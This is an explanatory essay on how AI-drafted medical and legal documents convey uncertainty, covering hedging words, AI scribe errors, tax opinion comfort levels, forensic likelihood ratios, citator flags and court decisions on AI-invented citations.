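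Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 40% chance of cancer and says "possibly", meaning it literally. A patient who thinks the doctor is being tactful may take this to mean "probably", or about 68%. If another doctor thinks the chance is 70% and says "possibly" to be kind, a patient who takes the word literally will be falsely reassured. Later work by Juanchich and Sirota found that patients often, though not always, recognise such understatements correctly. Patients reading a printed report can't ask it for clarification.

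Severity had the opposite effect in Patt and Schrag's hurricane experiment, perhaps because people expect forecasters to exaggerate dangers and doctors to play them down.

It is unclear whether patients would expect either from a chatbot. A program that turns a 40% score into "possibly" isn't being tactful, but a model that learned from doctors' letters may have picked up their habit of softening. Giving the number and putting the kindness in a separate sentence leaves patients much less to interpret: "About 40 in 100 people with this result have cancer. I know that waiting for the biopsy is hard."

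### "Probably" and "may" in medical evidence

Systematic reviews, which pool the research on a treatment, use similar words for another purpose. Many follow GRADE, a system for rating how far the evidence supports an estimate. Reviewers consider the risk of bias, how precise and consistent the results are, whether the studies address the question directly, and whether unfavourable results may have gone unpublished. The rating then determines which verb the reviewers use, as *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* sets out. *Nutrimedia*, a website that assesses nutrition claims for the public, converts the same ratings into verdicts.

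| Certainty of the evidence | GRADE wording | Nutrimedia's verdict on a supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| High | Reduces the risk | True |
| Moderate | Probably reduces the risk | Probably true |
| Low | May reduce the risk | Possibly true |
| Very low | Effects are very uncertain | Uncertain |

This is a system of marks, since each word signals how far to trust a claim. But the words are easy to misread. Suppose there is moderate evidence from trials that a drug cuts strokes from 4 to 3 per 100 people. Reviewers will write that the drug "probably reduces" strokes. A patient could take this to mean that the drug will probably help them, although on these figures it prevents a stroke in only one person in 100.

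There is little evidence on whether readers understand the GRADE words as intended. Readers disagree about what ordinary words such as "possible" mean, which gives some reason for concern. Nutrimedia's verdicts at least make clear that the doubt is about the claim.

An AI system that summarises such a review can overstate weak evidence by dropping "may" to make a sentence smoother. It can also understate strong evidence by adding "may" because it isn't sure it has read the review correctly. It should keep the reviewers' wording and state any doubt of its own separately, for instance by writing "I couldn't open the full review".

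### Errors in AI-drafted notes

Many clinics now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the doctor to correct and sign. In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, a physician rated 68 such notes from an orthopaedic office. The average was 4.3 out of 5, but six notes (8.8%) scored 3 or less because of critical inaccuracies. In five of those, the system had put background words or scraps of conversation into the medical content, and the sixth repeated a three-word phrase that nobody had said.

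Other errors are harder to spot because they are plausible. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary of a simulated patient record that mentioned a decision to increase diabetes medication "due to worsening control". The dose had gone up only because the patient was tolerating the drug, and the blood test that would have shown worsening control hadn't been done yet. A clinician caught the error by checking the full record. A good mark would have covered only the invented reason, since the rest of the sentence was true.

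Human review removes most errors but not all. *For the record* (2026), a review, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review of notes made by speech recognition. That technology transcribes speech, so the figures may not apply to a language model that composes a note. The same paper warns that omissions are especially hard to catch. Marks would be little help with those, because a draft that leaves out a penicillin allergy has no sentence about it to mark.

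Checking also takes time. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared notes that 164 emergency clinicians wrote with and without AI. Their median editing time was 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 without, not a significant difference. They finished the notes earlier with AI, apparently because they started sooner.

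Marks on unsupported statements might help doctors spend those minutes on the right passages, but trials of such marks in clinical drafts are hard to find. Suppose a note contains 40 statements, two of them unsupported, and the detector from the earlier examples catches 75% of errors and wrongly marks 10% of correct statements. The doctor would see about five marks per note, fewer than a third of them on real errors, and would miss an average of one error in every two notes by checking only the marked statements. The doctor would therefore still have to read the whole note, and doctors already override most prescribing alerts. A scribe has an advantage over a chatbot because it can compare each statement with a recording or a medical record, as Xu and colleagues' system did with quotes.

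Slightly more evidence exists on AI text for patients, though not on marks in it. Xanthos describes an experiment in which 803 people read either a brain scan report or an AI-simplified version. The simplified version raised comprehension slightly, from 5.61 to 5.78 out of 7, and made no significant difference to anxiety. The experiment used a single hypothetical report. Kim and colleagues' experiment with medical questions tested hedges, but on people whose own health was not at stake.

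### One doubtful finding, from draft to patient

Suppose a radiologist dictates a report on a patient with pain in the lower right abdomen, and an AI system drafts the text. The recording is unclear at one point, so the system adds a mark.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Draft for the radiologist | The appendix measures 8 mm **[recording unclear, may be 6 mm: check the scan]**, with mild inflammation in the surrounding fat. Appendicitis cannot be excluded. |
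| Signed report | The appendix measures 8 mm, with mild inflammation in the surrounding fat. Equivocal for appendicitis (about 45%). |
| Version for the patient | Your scan doesn't settle whether you have appendicitis. Your appendix is a little wider than usual, and the fat around it looks mildly inflamed. Of 100 people with results like yours, about 45 have appendicitis. Your doctors will examine you again before deciding whether to operate. |

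The radiologist must resolve the mark on "8 mm" before signing. Anyone with the scan can measure the appendix again, and the width matters because the median in the Bangkok study was 6 mm in negative reports and 8 mm in indeterminate ones. If the mark stayed in, a surgeon might think the scan itself was unclear. If the appendix cannot be measured, the radiologist should say so in the report and give no figure.

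The doubt about appendicitis belongs in the final text because it remains after the radiologist has read the scan properly. Deleting it along with the first mark would make the report look more certain than the evidence allows. The radiologist should still replace "cannot be excluded", which could mean 2% or 60%. The 45% comes from the Bangkok reports that stayed indeterminate after rereading. Another hospital should use its own records, because 40% of all patients in the Bangkok study had appendicitis, and the 45% would probably be lower where appendicitis is less common.

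The patient's version expresses the same probability as a count of people and avoids "possibly", which the patient might take as tact. The doctors have to supply the last sentence, because the scan report doesn't contain their plan. The system should write this version only after the radiologist has signed the report, or the patient could receive a measurement that nobody has checked.

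## Marks in legal writing

A legal draft can be doubtful because the law is unsettled, or because the AI system may have invented or misread an authority (a statute, court decision or other source that supports a legal argument). If the law is unsettled, checking the draft can't remove the doubt, so advice to the client should state how likely a court is to accept the argument. But anyone with a legal database can usually check whether a cited case exists and what it decided, and someone has to do this before anybody relies on the draft. By October 2026, a public database listed more than 2,000 court cases involving false AI citations or similar inventions.

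### Two doubts behind one "probably"

Suppose an invented tax law lets companies deduct the cost of "security equipment", and a storage company asks whether its guard dogs count. An AI system drafts this answer, in which the court case is invented too:

> The company can probably deduct the cost of its guard dogs. The statute covers "security equipment", and a court could read that to include trained animals. In *Harlow Storage v. Revenue Department* (2019), an appeal court allowed the deduction for a patrol horse.

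"Probably" covers both kinds of doubt here. No court has decided whether a dog is equipment, and the system hasn't checked that *Harlow* exists.

Suppose the argument has a 70% chance of success if *Harlow* is real and the draft describes it correctly, and a 40% chance otherwise. If the system thinks these two possibilities are equally likely, the overall chance is 55%. That figure is a fair summary of what the system knows, but it is poor advice, because a few minutes with a database will change it to 70% or 40%. A company that would claim the deduction only at 60% or better will drop the claim if it is told "55%", even though there was an even chance that looking up the case would have justified it.

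### From "not frivolous" to "will"

For decades, American tax lawyers have used graded language for unsettled law. A formal tax opinion states a "comfort level", the lawyer's judgment of how likely a tax position is to survive a challenge. Rothman (2011), in *Tax Opinion Practice*, attaches percentages to most of the levels, and the law firm Wood LLP gives its own figures.

| Level | Rothman | Wood LLP | Official number |
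|---|---|---|---|
| Will | 90–95% or more | "Nearly assured" | None |
| Should | 70–75% | About 60% | None |
| More likely than not | Above 50% | Above 50% | Above 50% |
| Substantial authority | 35–40% | About 40% | None |
| Realistic possibility of success | 33% | Not listed | About one in three, in regulations no longer in force |
| Reasonable basis | 20–30% | 20–25% | None |
| Not frivolous | No estimate | 10–20% | None |

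Rothman's percentages are a guess at the average answer experienced tax lawyers would give if forced to, not survey results. The two lists differ most on "should". Even lawyers who agreed on the numbers could disagree about a case, and Tax Notes Federal (2019) accepts that one competent adviser might say "more likely than not" where another says "should".

Outsiders could easily misread these terms. "Substantial authority" sounds stronger than "more likely than not" but ranks below it, and on both sets of figures a position at that level will lose more often than it wins. More than one treatment of the same item can have substantial authority. "Should" sounds like an opinion about what the law ought to be, and Rothman points out that such an opinion would be useless to a client.

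Some of the levels have legal consequences. According to The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions*, someone who prepares a tax return can generally avoid a penalty for an ordinary position if it has "substantial authority", or if it has a "reasonable basis" and the return discloses it. A tax shelter position must meet the "more likely than not" level, whether or not it is disclosed. The penalty is the greater of $1,000 or half of what the preparer earned from the return. So a tax lawyer who lowers the level from "substantial authority" to "reasonable basis" is also telling the client to disclose the position.

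Using Rothman's figures, a lawyer writing a US tax opinion would label the guard dog answer's 70% "should" and its 40% "substantial authority". The lawyer would label the combined 55% "more likely than not", which is wrong whether or not *Harlow* exists.

"More likely than not" is also different from "most likely". Rothman describes a transaction with three possible tax treatments, two with a 30% chance of being correct and one with a 40% chance. The last is the most likely to be correct, but no lawyer could say it was more likely than not. A chatbot that used the phrases interchangeably would overstate that treatment's chance of being correct.

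Rothman gives several reasons why tax lawyers resist numbers, including that numbers suggest more precision than legal judgment has and that nobody can run the same case many times to see how often it wins. Repeating a case isn't necessary to test a lawyer's calibration, however, because it can be measured across many different positions rated "should". In practice, most positions never reach a court, and the tax authorities presumably contest the weaker ones, so even a well-calibrated lawyer might lose more often than the label implies.

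Tax lawyers also add qualifiers such as "although not free from doubt". Rothman finds that they use these qualifiers inconsistently. A system that drafts opinions should leave them out unless it can specify the doubt.

### How jurors understand "weak support"

Courts must decide on uncertain evidence, and their standards of proof are only partly numerical. The usual standard in civil cases amounts to "more likely than not", which implies a threshold just above 50%. The criminal standard, "beyond reasonable doubt", has no official percentage.

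Forensic scientists avoid giving a probability of guilt. Instead, many report a likelihood ratio, which states how many times more probable the evidence is if it came from the suspect than if it came from someone else. The ratio multiplies the odds from the rest of the case:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

If a juror thinks there is a 20% chance that the suspect left a shoe print (odds of 1 to 4), a likelihood ratio of 4.5 raises that chance to 53% (odds of 4.5 to 4).

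Experts often replace the ratio with words. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, set out a scale based on European guidance:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the suspect being the source |
|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Weak |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong |
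| Above 1 million | Extremely strong |

Unlike the scales that intelligence analysts and climate scientists use, this one doesn't measure how likely a claim is to be true. If 10,000 people were equally likely to have left the print before the evidence was considered, "moderately strong" evidence with a ratio of 100 would raise the probability that the suspect left it to only about 1%. A juror would need a ratio of about 190,000 to be 95% sure.

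Words at the bottom of the scale can have the opposite of their intended effect. Martire and colleagues gave mock jurors evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.5. According to NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, people who saw the number thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty than before, while those who saw the official translation, "weak or limited" support, thought the defendant less likely to be guilty. Martire and colleagues call this the weak evidence effect. One plausible explanation is that jurors expect a prosecution expert to bring good evidence, so they hear "weak" as an admission that the case has failed.

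In a later experiment by Martire and colleagues, the effect also appeared when the expert used a cross on a line instead of words, placing it just to the guilty side of the middle.

Jurors also underestimate strong evidence, whether it is expressed in numbers or words. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and compared the likelihood ratio people received with the ratio implied by how far they changed their minds. People who received a ratio of a million often changed their minds as if it were less than ten. No format was consistently better. Across studies, people seemed to sort evidence into two classes, weak and strong, with the boundary at a ratio somewhere between 100 and 450.

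Some of this caution is reasonable. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 1,000 tests, a juror who knows this should treat a ratio of a million as roughly 1,000. But the juror would have to expect a false match in one test out of ten to treat it as ten. In some studies, the answer scale also hides some of people's confidence, because someone who can choose only whole percentages from 1 to 99 can't express a ratio above 9,801.

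Explaining likelihood ratios hardly helped people use them correctly. In an experiment by Thompson and colleagues with videoed testimony, 7 of 232 people who heard an explanation updated their beliefs correctly, compared with 2 of 272 who heard none. These figures exclude people whose answers could have been right by accident.

None of these experiments tested legal advice, but the weak evidence effect suggests avoiding the phrase "weak support". If a draft says there is "weak support" for deducting the cost of the guard dogs, the client may conclude that the law is against it, even if the cited authority slightly improves the company's chances. "About a 40% chance" would be harder to misread in this way.

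### Coloured flags beside a case

Lawyers have long used marks on individual authorities. A citator is a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision and marks it with a coloured symbol. According to LexisNexis, which sells the citator Shepard's, a red flag on Westlaw's rival service, KeyCite, means a case is no longer good law, and a yellow flag means a later court has treated it negatively. Shepard's also has orange for cases whose validity a court has questioned and green for positive treatment.

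The symbols are less reliable than they look. LLRX's *Is it a "Good" Case?* (2019) reviews a study by Paul Hellyer of 357 pairs of cases in which at least one of three citators had found that the later case treated the earlier one negatively. All three found negative treatment in only 53 of the pairs. Hellyer judged that Shepard's and KeyCite had missed or mislabelled about a third of the truly negative pairs, and Bloomberg Law's BCite more than two-thirds. The sample excluded any pair that all three had missed, so the true error rates could be higher.

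Some of the mistakes were serious. The US Supreme Court had overruled four of the cases in the sample, but each citator gave at least one of the four a milder label, and one citator did so for three.

In *Yellow Flag Fever*, Kirschenfeld (2016) found that Shepard's and KeyCite agreed on the most damaging later decision for only 31 of 116 cases with yellow flags on KeyCite. Shepard's doesn't mark one decision as the most damaging, so Kirschenfeld inferred it from the order of the results. The study also left out appeals within the same lawsuit, where the services probably agree more often.

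A yellow flag usually marks a minor issue. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) used 239 pairs of cases from Hellyer's data. For 132 of them, "distinguished" was an acceptable label, meaning that the later court found the earlier case didn't apply to its facts. Only 30 involved a precedent that a court had overruled or otherwise invalidated. A lawyer who sees many yellow flags for minor reasons may stop opening them, as doctors do with drug alerts.

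It isn't clear how often lawyers rely on a flag's colour alone. Kirschenfeld cited substantial anecdotal evidence that they accept the companies' claims almost without question, but knew of no study devoted to how lawyers use citators. A missing flag may be the greater danger, since a busy lawyer has little reason to investigate a case without one.

In *United States v. Medina-Luna* (2024), a federal appeals court found that Westlaw had wrongly put a red flag on one of the court's own precedents. *Unconditional guilty plea waives defects in waiver of indictment* identifies the precedent as *Miller v. Gammie*, which lets a three-judge panel treat an older ruling as overruled when it clearly conflicts with a later Supreme Court decision. According to JD Supra, the court blamed Westlaw's "shallow reading" but admitted that an unexplained note in one of its own opinions had caused the confusion.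 The flag was based on a real sentence in an opinion, and only someone who read further could see that it was mistaken.

Demir and Canbaz tested whether language models could do the citators' work. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the paragraphs in which a later court discussed a precedent and chose an acceptable label from five broad categories 79% of the time, but a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%. Gemini put nine of the 30 invalidated precedents in another category. With 16 narrower labels, GPT-5-mini scored highest, at 68%. These were fast, inexpensive models from 2025, and current ones would probably do better, but errors like these are why an AI system's statement that a case is "still good law" also needs checking.

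### False citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly false citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported an estimated 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The total had reached 1,398 by early May 2026. Vaquill AI, a company that tracks the database, found 2,184 on October 10, 1,492 of them from the United States.

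These totals work out to about five new entries a day in both periods of 2026, so the problem seems to be continuing at a high rate without accelerating. The totals depend on how quickly Charlotin finds decisions, and they leave out false citations that nobody noticed or that no court discussed.

Of the 50 most recent entries in the May version, 28 involve people who used AI while representing themselves in court, none of whom had to pay a penalty. Another 18 involve lawyers, and the database lists penalties for nine of them, from $1,000 to $17,200. Other lawyers received warnings, or the court struck out all or part of their briefs.

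Some sanctions are much heavier. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case over an attorney's false citations, then ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one attorney's filings, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. AI can invent evidence as well as legal authorities. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* covers a filing that contained police testimony ChatGPT had made up.

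False authorities have also appeared in decisions by judges and arbitrators. Charlotin lists a murder case, *Payne v. State*, in which Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order that included a prosecutor's false citations. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities.

Specialised legal tools, many of which search a database of real cases before answering, reduce the problem but don't remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research by Magesh and colleagues in which such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Three of the 50 entries in Charlotin's list name either a LexisNexis product or CoCounsel, another legal AI tool, as the one the lawyer used. The entries don't show whether the tool invented the case or the lawyer introduced the error later.

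### Who has to check, and what

Courts hold the lawyer responsible, whatever tool produced the error. JD Supra draws this lesson from *Medina-Luna*, where the error came from an established database and no AI was involved. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to court rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

The duty may extend to the other side's authorities. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports a hearing at which Presiding Justice Hector LaSalle scolded a lawyer for not pointing out that an opponent had relied on a legal standard that doesn't exist. The lawyer replied that he hadn't noticed the error.

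An "unverified" mark therefore can't stay in a court filing, because the lawyer who signs the filing is vouching for the citations. The mark belongs in a draft, as an instruction to the lawyer, and it has to specify what needs checking. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) lists invented cases, real case names with the wrong references, imaginary quotations and legal principles credited to the wrong source. A program that only confirms that a case exists would miss most of these errors.

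Of the 50 recent entries, 42 involved at least one invented authority or document. Another six involved only false quotations or misdescribed cases, and the remaining two didn't specify the error. Misdescribed cases are probably more common than these counts suggest, since an opponent can discover an invented case with one search but has to read a real one to see that the brief misdescribes it. A green tick that meant only "this case exists" could make lawyers less likely to read the case.

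For *Harlow*, the useful mark would be "not yet found in any database; confirm that the case exists, that it allowed the deduction for a horse, and that no later court has overruled it". If the system has access to a legal database, it should run the search itself and show the lawyer the relevant passage. The draft gives no reason to doubt the words "security equipment", but the lawyer should also check them against the statute because the whole argument depends on them.

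Suppose the lawyer finds the case and it supports the draft. The advice to the client could then read:

> We think there is about a 70% chance that a court would let you deduct the cost of the guard dogs. The statute covers "security equipment", and no court has decided whether that includes dogs. In *Harlow Storage v. Revenue Department* (2019), an appeal court allowed the deduction for a patrol horse, but the revenue department could argue that the case was wrongly decided.

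If the case doesn't exist, the lawyer should delete it and lower the estimate:

> We think there is about a 40% chance that a court would let you deduct the cost of the guard dogs. The statute covers "security equipment", and we found no decision on whether that includes animals.

If a system deleted the citation but kept "probably", the client would still have a conclusion that depended on an invented case. A system that removes a false authority therefore has to recheck every sentence that relied on it, including those that don't mention it.
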